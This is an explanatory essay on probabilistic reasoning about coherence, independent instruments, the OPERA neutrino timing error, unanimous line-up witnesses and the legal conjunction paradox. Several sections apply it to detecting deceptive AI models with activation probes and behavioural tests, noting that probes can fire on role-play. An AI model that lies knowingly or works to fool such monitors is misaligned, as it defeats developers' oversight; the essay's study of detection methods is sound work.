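|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 91% | 94% |
| 1/10 | 82% | 86% |
| 1/4 | 60% | 60% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 31% |

The story is more probable in Barton if the witnesses are good and more probable in Ashby if they are poor. To find the exact point where the order changes, subtract Barton's denominator from Ashby's:

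0.1x − 0.5x² + 0.4x³ = 0.1x(1 − x)(1 − 4x)

For any x between zero and one, the sign depends on the last factor, which is positive below 1/4 and negative above it. Good witnesses seldom make more than one mistake between them, so the main alternatives to the ten people who fit the whole description are those who fit all but one part of it. Ashby has twice as many of these as Barton. Poor witnesses are quite likely to make two mistakes, and Barton has sixty people who would fit the description if two parts of it were wrong.

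In Bovens and Hartmann's own example, which has a prior of 5%, the order of the two probabilities also reverses. The probabilities are 61% and 65% when x is 1/10, and 17% and 15% when x is 1/2. Bovens and Hartmann also give a method for producing such examples with more than three reports.

This is a problem for any measure of fit that depends only on the prior probabilities of the claims. The overlap is 0.25 in Ashby and 0.125 in Barton, and Ashby also scores higher on Shogenji's measure, by about 5.3 to 2.0 if the three features are equally common. Yet with good witnesses the Ashby story is less probable. A measure that scored Barton higher would be wrong when the witnesses are poor. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no measure can rank all sets of claims so that, other things being equal, a more coherent set is always more probable. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points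 out that the example rules out only measures that give the two towns different scores, because a measure that scored them equally would not be wrong in either case.

With two reports, equal reliability and equal priors, the order can't change. Since a2 is 1 − a0 − a1, the denominator can be written as

a0 + (1 − a0)x² + a1x(1 − x)

If two pairs have the same a0, their denominators differ only in the last term. Since x(1 − x) is positive whenever x is between zero and one, the pair with the smaller a1 is more probable at every level of reliability. That pair also has the larger overlap, a0 / (a0 + a1), so the overlap measure always orders pairs with the same a0 correctly.

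Suppose that 35 of 100 suspects are tall and 10 limp, and everyone who limps is tall. Suppose also that 20 have red hair and 20 have an accent, and 10 have both. Each pair of traits is shared by 10 suspects, but 25 have only one of the first pair, while 20 have only one of the second. Bovens and Hartmann write that all existing measures agree in this case, but Shogenji's measure is higher for height and limp, at 2.9 against 2.5. When x is 1/4, the probability that both reports are true is 49% for height and limp, and 52% for red hair and an accent.

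The order can also change with two reports if the priors differ. In another example from Bovens and Hartmann, the first pair of claims has a prior of 20% and a 70% chance that exactly one claim is false. For the second pair, both figures are 10%. After the reports, the second pair is more probable when x is 1/10 (85% to 74%), but the first is more probable when x is 1/2 (35% to 29%).

### Olsson's impossibility theorem

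Olsson proved a separate impossibility result using witnesses who make exactly the same statement, the case that had seemed safest for coherence. The theorem assumes the following:

- Two independent witnesses both assert a claim that has a prior probability of h.
- As in the model of witnesses who guess, each witness is completely reliable with probability r and otherwise asserts the claim with probability h, whether or not it is true.
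- A fair comparison between two cases keeps r the same but may change h.

Here h takes the place of one divided by the number of suspects. The probability of the claim after both reports is

[h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)]

As before, this probability falls and then rises as h increases. It is lowest at h = r/(1 + r), and the proof depends on this value changing with r.

Because the two statements are the same, a measure of coherence can depend only on h. Suppose that it gives "Steve" twice, with an h of 10%, a higher score than "Steve, Martin or David" twice, with an h of 30%. If the witnesses are unreliable, with an r of 5%, the lowest point is at about 5%, so the probability is rising at both values of h. The claim about Steve reaches 21% and the claim about the three men reaches 37%, so the measure is wrong. If it gives the three men the higher score instead, it is wrong when r is 50%.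 The lowest point is then at 33%, so the probability is falling at both values, and the claim about Steve reaches 93% while the other reaches 89%. Olsson shows that the same can be done for any two values of h below a half, so a measure that is never wrong must give all of those the same score. It must also give that score to any h of a half or more, because a claim with a suitably chosen lower h can end up either more or less probable, depending on r. A measure can therefore avoid error only by giving every case of complete agreement the same score, as the overlap measure does, and then it cannot help anyone choose between them.

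Whether this matters depends on the third assumption. Olsson argues that the prior should not be held fixed, because it is too closely tied to coherence to be one of the "other things" that must be equal. Shogenji's measure, for example, equals 1/h when the reports agree completely. Bovens and Hartmann do hold the prior fixed. The theorem then loses its force, since two cases with the same h and the same r have the same probability. Bovens and Hartmann's example with three reports still works because it uses equal priors.

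The same figures count against the more ambitious claim that a highly coherent story must be highly probable. Two witnesses who name Steve agree perfectly in both cases, but the probability that they are right is 21% in one and 93% in the other. Huemer (2006) reports in *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book on the subject, that high coherence cannot guarantee a high probability of truth and that greater coherence does not in general mean greater probability.

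### Replies to the impossibility results

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann give up the idea that any two sets of claims can be compared for coherence. They divide a story's probability after the reports by the probability it would have reached, from the same prior, if all the sources had made the same statement. One set is more coherent than another only if this fraction is larger at every level of reliability. If the order changes with reliability, neither set is more coherent.

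Bovens and Hartmann's main example is a search for a corpse in Tokyo, on a map with 100 equally likely squares. One pair of witnesses reports squares 41–60 and 51–70, and another pair reports 39–61 and 50–72. The second pair's reports have more squares in common (12 against 10), but also more squares that only one witness mentions (22 against 20). By Bovens and Hartmann's fraction, the second pair fits better when x is below about 0.3 and the first fits better above that, so it gives no overall ranking. The overlap measure favours the second pair and Shogenji's measure favours the first. Bovens and Hartmann expect that people forced to choose would also be split.

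A partial ranking of this kind supports the common-sense view where it applies. If one set ranks above another of the same size, and the priors and the reliability of the sources are equal, the higher-ranked story is always more probable. But the ranking sometimes cannot order two sets even when intuition clearly favors one. *A Corrective to Bovens and Hartmann's Measure of Coherence*, by Meijs, compares three claims about a bird that support one another (it is black, it is a crow and it has a lifelong mate) with three unrelated claims, about a chair, electrons and the day of the week. Each of the six claims has a prior of 10%. With suitable probabilities for the birds, the unrelated claims have the higher fraction when x is 1/2, by 76% to 75%, so Bovens and Hartmann's ranking cannot place the bird claims above them. Meijs traced the fault to their requirement that claims which are always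 true or false together count as maximally coherent.

Hartmann and Trpin (2024), in *A New Posterior Probability-Based Measure of Coherence*, accept that criticism and instead divide by the probability that the story would have reached if its claims had been unrelated but had the same priors. Their measure also gives only a partial ranking, but it ranks the first Tokyo situation above the second at every level of reliability. So experts on coherence still disagree about which of two simple stories fits together better, even when every probability is known. Hartmann and Bovens (2005), in *Why There Cannot be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, argued that coherence has several components, which no single number can capture.

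Staffan Angere, who studied the question with computer simulations, has defended coherence as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that can be right often enough to be useful. The examples here are compatible with that view. Ashby and Barton are never more than four percentage points apart, whereas better fit added 21 points for the two witnesses who named Steve. A heuristic is most useful to someone who cannot estimate the prior probabilities or the reliability of the sources. The formula is better for anyone who can estimate them.

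Schubert and Olsson instead ask whether coherence is a sign that the witnesses are reliable. They prove that it is, by Shogenji's measure, when either all the witnesses are reliable or none is. The case of two witnesses shows why. Two reliable witnesses will make their reports only if both claims are true, which has probability P(A and B). Two unreliable witnesses, who assert each claim with its prior probability whatever the facts, will make the same reports with probability P(A) × P(B). The first probability divided by the second is both Shogenji's measure and the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the witnesses are reliable.

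More coherent reports can therefore be more likely to come from reliable witnesses but less likely to be true. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that both witnesses are reliable. If they both say "Steve", which is the more coherent pair of reports, that chance rises to 9%, and the probability that they are right rises from 10% to 18%. If they both say "Steve, Martin or David", the chance that they are reliable rises to only 3%, but the probability that they are right is 32%, because it was 30% to begin with.

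Schubert and Olsson say that the link between coherence and reliability is not completely general. It does not transfer easily to a probe and a behavioural test, because one can work well while the other is useless. Two probes trained on the same labels are closer to the case where both are reliable or both are unreliable. But if the labels are bad, both probes will probably make the same mistakes, and the calculation assumes that unreliable witnesses make their errors independently.

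### Two methods that are not equally reliable

All these rankings assume that the sources are equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann defend this as an idealisation, since people can judge how well a story fits together without knowing who told it. They also show that the rankings can fail when reliability varies. In one set, two claims are equivalent and a third rarely goes with them. In another, all three claims nearly always go together, so this set is more coherent. But if the sources for the first two claims are good and the source for the third is almost worthless, the first set can get a larger share of the boost that perfect agreement would have given it, because the third report barely counts and the other two claims fit perfectly.

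With two sources of different reliability, x1 and x2, the probability that both reports are true is

a0 / (a0 + f1x1 + f2x2 + a2x1x2)

Here f1 is the prior probability that only the first claim is false, and f2 the prior probability that only the second is. The two ways of being half right now have different weights, which can reverse the order of the stories even with two reports and equal priors. In the example of the suspects who are tall or limp, suppose that a good witness has an x of 1/20 and a poor one an x of 1/2. If the good witness reports the limp and the poor one the height, the story's probability reaches 78%. If they swap, it reaches 41%. The story about red hair and an accent reaches 58% either way. The limp is the claim that is most often false when the other is true, so a good witness helps most there.

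The same holds for a probe and a behavioural test. In the worked example, whose figures are invented, x is 1/40 for the probe and 1/10 for the test. Suppose that 2% of models both lie knowingly and are prone to misconduct, 10% lie knowingly without being prone to misconduct, perhaps because they are playing a role, and 3% are prone to misconduct without knowingly lying. After both findings, the probability that both claims are true is 61%. If we swap the 10% and the 3%, it is 72%. Neither overlap nor Shogenji's measure would show this difference, because both are the same in the two cases, as is the prior.

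For a developer with two such methods, good fit between the findings is therefore a reason to look at the probabilities behind it, not further evidence. The formula already includes the fit through the prior probabilities that the claims are true together or separately. A developer who uses the formula and then becomes more confident because the findings "make sense together" has counted the fit twice.

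The formula also shows which method to improve. In the 61% case, the most likely alternative to the whole story is a model that lies knowingly but is not prone to misconduct, and only the behavioural test can rule that out. Doubling the test's likelihood ratio to 20 raises the probability from 61% to 75%, while doubling the probe's to 80 raises it only to 64%, even though the probe is the stronger method.

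## The same instrument twice or two instruments once

In September 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to travel faster than light. CERN, near Geneva, had sent a beam of them through the Earth's crust to the OPERA detector, 730 km away at Gran Sasso in Italy. Based on more than 15,000 recorded events, they appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds before light would have. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) says that months of checks had found no instrumental cause and that the team asked for independent measurements from other experiments.

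Meanwhile the OPERA team repeated its own measurement. CERN makes its neutrinos by firing protons at a target, and the original proton pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team could match neutrinos to protons only statistically. In autumn 2011 CERN sent pulses of 3 nanoseconds, short enough to time each neutrino separately. The team detected about 20 neutrinos, and they were early by about the same amount. This ruled out an error in the matching, but the rest of the apparatus was the same.

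That winter the team found the fault. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried a time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to OPERA's underground clock, and one cable was not properly connected. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) report in the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that this delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and neutrinos seemed to arrive early. An oscillator that ticked slightly too fast had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. After both corrections the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

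ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, provided a check from outside the OPERA team. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed seven neutrinos from the same short pulses and found an average difference from light of 0.3 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0. ICARUS and OPERA shared the beam, the monitor at CERN that marked the start time, the GPS link between the two laboratories and the survey of the distance. The ICARUS detector and fibre were separate from OPERA's, and the ICARUS team had measured the fibre's delay in December 2011.

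An error in anything the two experiments shared would have shifted both results. Since only OPERA's neutrinos were early, the fault very probably lay in equipment that only OPERA used, although the ICARUS result could not show which part was faulty. If ICARUS had also found early neutrinos, physicists would have had less reason to suspect OPERA's cable but just as much reason to suspect the measured distance, because a surveying error of 18 metres would have made neutrinos look 60 nanoseconds early in both detectors.

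A third check shared even less with the original measurement. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used 306 muons, particles from cosmic rays, that had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector about 160 metres away. This test needed neither the beam nor the distance to CERN. OPERA's clock was off by 73 nanoseconds relative to LVD's from August 2008 to December 2011, which covers all the neutrino data. In May 2012 ICARUS timed 25 more neutrinos, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives a difference of 0.10 nanoseconds between their travel time and light's. In June CERN announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

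### When repeating beats a second instrument

Philosophers call the principle behind OPERA's request the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* showed that this can be false if "varied" means "from separate instruments".

In a simplified version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, and then it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the hypothesis H is true. Suppose that one instrument gives two positive reports. If H is true, this happens when the instrument is reliable, or when it is a randomiser and comes up positive twice. If H is false, only a randomiser can do it. The probabilities are

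- r + (1 − r)a² if H is true
- (1 − r)a² if H is false

The likelihood ratio for the same instrument used twice is therefore

1 + r / [(1 − r)a²]

A single report has the ratio 1 + r / [(1 − r)a]. Two separate instruments, each reliable or not independently of the other, give conditionally independent reports, so their ratios multiply:

{1 + r / [(1 − r)a]}²

To compare the two strategies, expand the square, remove the 1 from both expressions and multiply what is left by (1 − r)²a² / r. Two instruments are then better exactly when

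r + 2a(1 − r) > 1 − r

which simplifies to

(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

The table gives the likelihood ratios for three kinds of instrument.

| r | a | One positive report | Same instrument twice | Two instruments once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 43.9 | 27.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 16 | 151 | 256 |

In the top row, repeating the test with a doubtful instrument raises the probability of H more than using a new, equally doubtful one, because matching reports are also evidence that the instrument works. As Bovens and Hartmann put it, "we feel more confident that the instrument is not a randomizer". If the prior probability of H is 10%, one positive report raises it to 37% but leaves the instrument only 30% likely to be reliable. A randomiser that gives a positive report one time in ten would rarely do so twice in a row, so a second positive report from the same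 instrument raises the probability that it is reliable to 81% and the probability of H to 83%. If the second report comes from a new instrument, the probability of H reaches only 76%.

This advantage shrinks when a randomiser often comes up positive, as in the middle row, because two positive reports then do little to show whether the instrument is a randomiser. It also shrinks when the instrument was already likely to be good. The same reasoning applies to the two witnesses who depended on the same street lamp, with a guess in place of a random report.

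The model has a strange consequence for long runs of reports, a subject discussed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001). In the middle row, different instruments add more confidence than one used repeatedly for two to eleven positive reports. From the twelfth report onwards, the single instrument adds more, because a coin-flipper would produce twelve positives in a row with a probability of only 1 in 4,096. In this model, an experimenter can therefore check an untrustworthy instrument just by repeating the measurement, since a randomiser will eventually give conflicting reports.

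### Instruments that are stuck

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable instruments in science seldom give random results, as coin tosses do. He imagines an economist who wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits raise French unemployment, and who computes a correlation from data on many countries. If the correlation is misleading because some other factor drives both quantities, computing it again will give the same number. The same would happen if the economist had mistakenly loaded the prices of two kinds of fish in a Rotterdam market. Claveau thought that physicists would have been unimpressed by an exact repetition of the OPERA experiment for the same reason.

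He therefore replaced the randomiser with an instrument that is stuck. With probability a, an unreliable instrument is stuck on positive, and otherwise it is stuck on negative. The chance that its first report is positive is the same as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but after one positive report it is certain to give another. Two positive reports from the same instrument are therefore as probable as one, whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio falls to the figure for a single report. In the top row of the table it drops from 43.9 to 5.3, while two separate instruments still give 27.9. In this model, two independent instruments always give a higher likelihood ratio than one used twice.

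Claveau left out a third kind of unreliability, in which an instrument is off by a fixed amount. You can still work out the time from a slow clock if you know how slow it is. OPERA's fault turned out to be of this kind. Once the team had measured the error, it could use the measurements from 2009 to 2011, and they gave the right speed.

Real instruments also make random errors when they are working properly. Osimani and Landes built a model that includes both random error and bias, and *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes 2020) compares it with the other models. A good source has a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F. A biased source reports positives more often whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its rates, D* and F*, are both higher. Such bias might come from a sponsor who wants a positive result.

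Here using the same instrument twice gives stronger evidence than using two instruments only if the biased state has a higher likelihood ratio than the good one (D*/F* > D/F). Suppose that a good instrument detects 60% of true cases with 20% false alarms, a ratio of 3, and a biased one detects 95% with 25% false alarms, a ratio of 3.8. If the two states are equally likely, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 12.3 when they come from one instrument and 11.9 when they come from two. This exception is hardly worrying, because the "biased" instrument in it is the better one, and two instruments still give stronger evidence when bias makes an instrument less informative.

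### Partly independent instruments

OPERA and ICARUS were partly independent instruments, and Claveau used them as an example when he extended his model to cover partial independence. The extended model adds a scale d that runs from 0 for fully shared reliability to 1 for full independence. The probability that both instruments are reliable is r to the power 1 + d, so it falls from r to r² as d rises from 0 to 1. He treated the probabilities that both are stuck on positive, or both on negative, the same way.

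More independence usually strengthened the evidence. The exceptions arose only when each instrument had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. In some of them, slightly less than full independence gave stronger evidence. In others, a second positive report lowered the probability of the hypothesis because it was mainly evidence that both instruments were stuck.

Landes found that the scale produces negative probabilities for some values. Suppose each instrument has a 2.5% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one has a 90% chance of being stuck on positive, and d is 0.2. The probability that the first instrument is reliable and the second is stuck on positive is then −0.03%. Landes proposed a simpler scale, a weighted average of the two extremes, and proved that with this scale more independence always gives stronger support in Claveau's model.

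Landes's scale averages the two extremes, which amounts to assuming that the two instruments are in effect one with probability c and independent otherwise. For stuck instruments, this gives the same formula as for a witness who may have copied another's story, and a larger c always makes the second report weaker evidence. With r at 0.3 and a at 0.1, independent instruments give a likelihood ratio of 27.9, but a 10% chance that they share their reliability cuts it by about half, to 14.0.

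Some of Claveau's counterexamples involve no negative probabilities, so the thesis can still fail. Landes attributes these to the odd path the scale takes between its extremes, and claims only that degrees of independence have not yet raised new problems for the thesis. That seems fair, because anyone relying on one of these counterexamples would have to explain why two real instruments would be related in that particular way.

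### New questions for the same instrument

Experimenters can vary which consequence of a hypothesis they test, even if they keep the same instrument. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish this from varying the instrument. A hypothesis usually makes several observations more likely without guaranteeing any of them. Climate change, for instance, makes a warm year more likely both in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe. An experimenter can test one of these consequences repeatedly or test a new one each time.

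In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the hypothesis has a prior of 50%. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The instrument has a 75% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, a 33% chance of being stuck on positive. They give the figures for a single instrument, and those for two can be calculated from their formulas.

| Evidence, all positive | Probability of the hypothesis |
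|---|---|
| One report | 79% |
| Same instrument, same consequence again | 79% |
| Same instrument, a new consequence | 67% |
| Two instruments, same consequence | 94% |
| Two instruments, two consequences | 93% |

A second positive report about a new consequence lowers the probability from 79% to 67%. Even if the hypothesis is true, the new consequence holds only a third of the time, so a reliable instrument would most likely have given a negative report. An instrument stuck on positive would always give a positive one. The probability that the instrument is stuck on positive therefore rises to 67%, from 8% at the start and 39% after one report. Bovens and Hartmann found the same kind of drop with randomising instruments.

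The failure can occur even when the instrument is probably reliable to begin with, as it is in Claveau and Grenier's example. Across the possible settings of their model, testing a new consequence is worse than retesting the old one in 28% of cases if the reports share an instrument, and in 18% if they do not. These percentages don't measure how common such cases are in practice. Claveau and Grenier also find failures at intermediate degrees of independence, however reliable the sources, but those results use the scale that Landes criticised. The figures in the table do not depend on that scale. In this example, the choice of instrument matters far more than the choice of consequence.

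### When everyone agrees

If one positive report too many can be evidence of a stuck instrument, a long unanimous run should be stronger evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in police line-ups. In the experiments it draws on, witnesses identified the culprit 52% of the time when the culprit was present, and 80% of witnesses still picked someone when the culprit was absent. If those mistaken picks are spread evenly over a six-person line-up, an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being chosen.

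Now suppose a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. The table shows the probability of guilt after a unanimous run of identifications, given a prior probability of 50%.

| Witnesses, all choosing the suspect | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
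|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 54% | 50% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide weaker evidence than three. In a fair line-up, each witness fails to identify a guilty suspect nearly half the time, so all ten would identify the suspect in only about one case in 700, compared with about one in three in a biased line-up. Unanimity among ten witnesses is therefore strong evidence of bias, even when bias is rare.

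Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud under which a court had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The court for ordinary capital cases had 23 judges, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses leave the probability of guilt barely above one half.

This result depends heavily on assuming that the bias affects all the witnesses or none, and that a biased line-up carries no information. Police might instead spoil the procedure for only some witnesses. If biased line-ups still picked out guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, the probability would fall as bias came to look likely, then slowly climb again as the weak evidence accumulated. The fall also requires the biased method to give positive reports more often than a good method does when the hypothesis is true. Claveau's perfect instrument always gives a positive report when the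 hypothesis is true, so a repeated report from it leaves the probability unchanged.

### Rerunning a probe or running a behavioural test

After a probe fires on a model, a developer can run the same probe on new prompts or give the model a behavioural test, which changes the instrument as well as what is examined.

How a probe is unreliable depends on where its errors come from. A probe is a fixed calculation on a model's activations, so running it twice on the same text gives the same score. Running it on new prompts can give a conflicting result. If the original score was just over the threshold by accident, the probe is behaving like a randomiser and will probably not fire on the next prompt. If the threshold is too low throughout, the probe resembles OPERA's clock, and the developer can correct it once the size of the error is known. But many errors recur across prompts. The deception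 probes that Gupta and colleagues tested fired on sarcasm and on scripted lies. A probe that responds to fiction will fire on every prompt that makes the model play a part, so it is stuck on prompts of that kind.

New prompts therefore help only as far as they remove the suspected cause. OPERA's rerun with short pulses removed one possible error but left the loose cable in place. A developer who suspects that role-play set off the probe learns more from one prompt without a fictional frame than from twenty prompts with a fictional frame.

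The worked example with a 2% prior can show what is at stake. One probe alarm had raised the probability of misalignment to 45%. Suppose, again with invented figures, that misaligned models which have set off the probe do so again on 90% of new prompts. Among sound models that have set it off, half did so because of some lasting feature that will set it off every time, and the rest do so again only 2% of the time. The probabilities are then:

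| Evidence after the first alarm | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|
| The probe fires on one new prompt | 59% |
| It fires on two out of two | 57% |
| It fires on five out of five | 49% |
| It fires on ten out of ten | 36% |
| It stays silent on one new prompt | 14% |
| The behavioural test is positive | 89% |
| The behavioural test is negative | 30% |

After one rerun, further alarms add almost no evidence, because the rerun has already removed the accidental false alarms and left the lasting ones. Ten alarms out of ten make the model look safer than the first alarm alone did, for the same reason that ten unanimous witnesses can be less convincing than three. A developer who saw this streak should suspect the probe rather than count ten confirmations.

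The rerun is much more useful when the probe doesn't fire, which lowers the probability to 14%. Rerunning the probe is therefore an easy way to expose a false alarm, but a behavioural test is a better way to confirm a true one. If the developer would act only above 80%, no number of reruns could justify action here, but one positive behavioural test could.

Which second test gives stronger confirmation depends on two rates among sound models that have already set off the probe. Let t be the proportion that set it off again on a new prompt, and s the proportion that misbehave in the behavioural test. A second alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/t and misbehaviour has one of 0.5/s, so the behavioural test gives stronger confirmation when t is more than 1.8 times s. In the example s is 5%, so rerunning the probe would be better only if fewer than 9% of its false alarms recurred. If the feature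 that causes the probe's false alarms also makes sound models misbehave, and s is 20%, the break-even point rises to 36%.

Developers can estimate t without settling any philosophical question about instruments. Bovens and Hartmann describe how an archaeologist might check a dating technique on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. Developers can check a probe in a similar way by collecting models that are almost certainly sound, picking out those the probe flags, and counting how many it flags again when the prompts change. The muons that crossed both OPERA and LVD served the same purpose. They showed how far OPERA's clock was out and for how long, though they didn't measure how fast neutrinos travel.

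## A civil claim with two elements: the conjunction paradox

A probe and a behavioural test can both be evidence that a model is misaligned. They can also be evidence for separate claims, one about the model's internal state and one about its conduct. Civil claims are often divided into parts, which lawyers call elements. For example, a person who sues over a car crash has to prove both that the defendant drove negligently and that the negligence caused the injury.

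In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which scholars who apply probability to law read as a probability above 50%. Suppose a claim has two elements, and a jury thinks that each is 70% probable and that, given the evidence, they are independent. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the claim as a whole falls short of the standard even though each element meets it.

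Cohen described this difficulty in his 1977 book, *The Probable and the Provable*. He thought that common-law courts follow a conjunction principle, under which "A and B" meets the standard of proof if A and B each meet it. The principle doesn't hold for probabilities, and Cohen took this as a reason to doubt that legal proof is a matter of mathematical probability.

The gap widens as a claim gains elements. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, describe a negligence case with three elements, each proved to 60%, in which the whole claim is only 21.6% probable. For a claim to pass 50%, two equally well-proved independent elements must each reach about 71%, three must each reach about 79%, and five must each reach about 87%. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, point out the further oddity that the proof needed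 for one element depends on how well the plaintiff has proved the other. Causation needs only 62.5% if negligence is proved to 80%, but 83% if negligence is proved to 60%.

### Two facts or one

Suppose that two witnesses are each right 70% of the time, that they make their mistakes independently, and that each fact is as likely to be true as false before anyone testifies. Both witnesses are then right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time, and only one is right the other 42% of the time. If each witness testifies to a different fact, the probability that both facts are true is 49%. If they agree about a single fact, they are either both right or both wrong, so the probability that the fact is true is 49/(49 + 9), or about 84%.

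If one witness testifies to negligence and the other to causation, all of these cases remain possible. The claim is true only if both witnesses are right, so its probability is 49%.

If both witnesses say that the defendant ran a red light, they must both be right or both be wrong. Their agreement rules out the 42% chance that only one is right, leaving odds of 49 to 9 that the defendant ran the light, or 84%. Corroboration adds confidence only by removing these mixed cases, which remain possible when the witnesses testify to separate facts.

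Facts that usually go together fall in between. Suppose each fact still has a 50% prior, but the two are both true or both false 80% of the time. After one witness testifies to each fact, the probability that both are true is 72%.

### Dawid's reply

In 1987 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that the difficulty comes from looking at the final probability instead of the support that the evidence gives. The whole claim ended less probable than its elements, but it also started less probable. With even priors, two independent elements have a 25% chance of both being true, or odds of 1 to 3. After the testimony the odds are 49 to 51, so the evidence has multiplied them by 2.9. The odds on each element went from even to 7 to 3, an increase by a factor of only 2.3. Dawid wrote that, "suitably measured", the support from several independent testimonies together "exceeds that supplied by any of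 its constituents".

How far this holds depends on the measure and the evidence. The table gives figures for the whole claim, with those for the better-supported element in brackets.

| Change in the two elements | Gain in percentage points | Posterior divided by prior | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70%, 50% to 70% | 24 (20) | 1.96 (1.4) | 2.9 (2.3) |
| 50% to 90%, 50% to 60% | 29 (40) | 2.2 (1.8) | 3.5 (9) |
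| 10% to 70%, 10% to 70% | 48 (60) | 49 (7) | 95 (21) |

Only the ratio of posterior to prior always favours the whole claim, because for independent elements it is the product of two ratios that are both above one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak showed in 2019 that the likelihood ratio for a composite claim can be lower than the ratios for its elements. In the middle row, for example, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 for the whole claim and 9 for its stronger element. This matters for Dawid's reply because Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) argue that the likelihood ratio is the best measure of the value of evidence.

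Dawid's claim can fail only to a limited extent. If each item of evidence bears only on its own element, the evidence multiplies the odds of the whole civil claim by at least the smaller of the two items' likelihood ratios. The civil claim can be false because negligence is missing, because causation is missing, or because both are. Each of these alternatives makes the evidence less probable by at least that smaller ratio, so the same is true of all three combined.

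Dawid's reply explains why the plaintiff's evidence seems good even though the claim is probably false, but it doesn't tell the court how much support is enough to find the defendant liable. Stefaniak and Urbaniak describe a rule from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in which the threshold is the prior odds against the claim multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a mistaken finding of liability to the gain from a correct one. If the loss and the gain are equal, a claim with prior odds of 1 to 3 needs evidence that raises its odds by a factor of 3. The plaintiff's evidence raises them by a factor of 2.9, so the plaintiff loses by the same small margin as before.

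If a court instead found for the plaintiff whenever the evidence favoured the claim at all, a plaintiff who raised the probability of each element from 50% to 51% would win on a claim that is 26% probable. A standard of proof based on support alone therefore does not ensure that the winning side is probably right.

The result also depends heavily on the claim's starting probability. If a court starts the whole claim at 50%, two independent elements must each start at 71%. The same two witnesses then raise each element to 85% and the whole claim to 72%. This differs from Cohen's case, where the elements end at 70%.

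### Proof of each element as a necessary condition

Schwartz and Sober attribute the paradox to the legal rule. It arises only if a plaintiff who proves every element wins, and a plaintiff wins only if the whole claim meets the standard of proof. Probability theory doesn't require the first condition. If proving each element is necessary for winning but not sufficient, a jury can find each element 70% probable, find the claim 49% probable and decide for the defendant without contradicting itself. The evidence scholar Dale Nance had made this point briefly in 1986.

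Schwartz and Sober reviewed American jury instructions and found that most fit this reading. One exception is a District of Columbia instruction, which Irvine (2024) quotes in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, that requires jurors to find for the plaintiff if the plaintiff proves each element. Special verdict forms, on which jurors answer questions about particular issues, also leave the matter unclear.

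This answer leaves what Schwartz and Sober call a "probability gap", in which plaintiffs prove every element and still lose. They argue that scholars have exaggerated the gap by treating the elements as independent. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of negligence by the probability of causation given negligence. If each element is 70% likely on its own, the claim passes 50% when the probability of causation given negligence is above 71.4%. A jury would therefore find for the plaintiff if assuming that the defendant drove badly raised its estimate of causation slightly, from 70% to 72%.

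But the most famous version of the paradox is a close case, and dependence helps much less in weaker ones. With both elements at 51%, causation would have to be 98% probable given negligence for the whole claim to pass 50%. Stefaniak and Urbaniak write that the difficulties generally survive when the elements are dependent and get worse as the number of elements grows.

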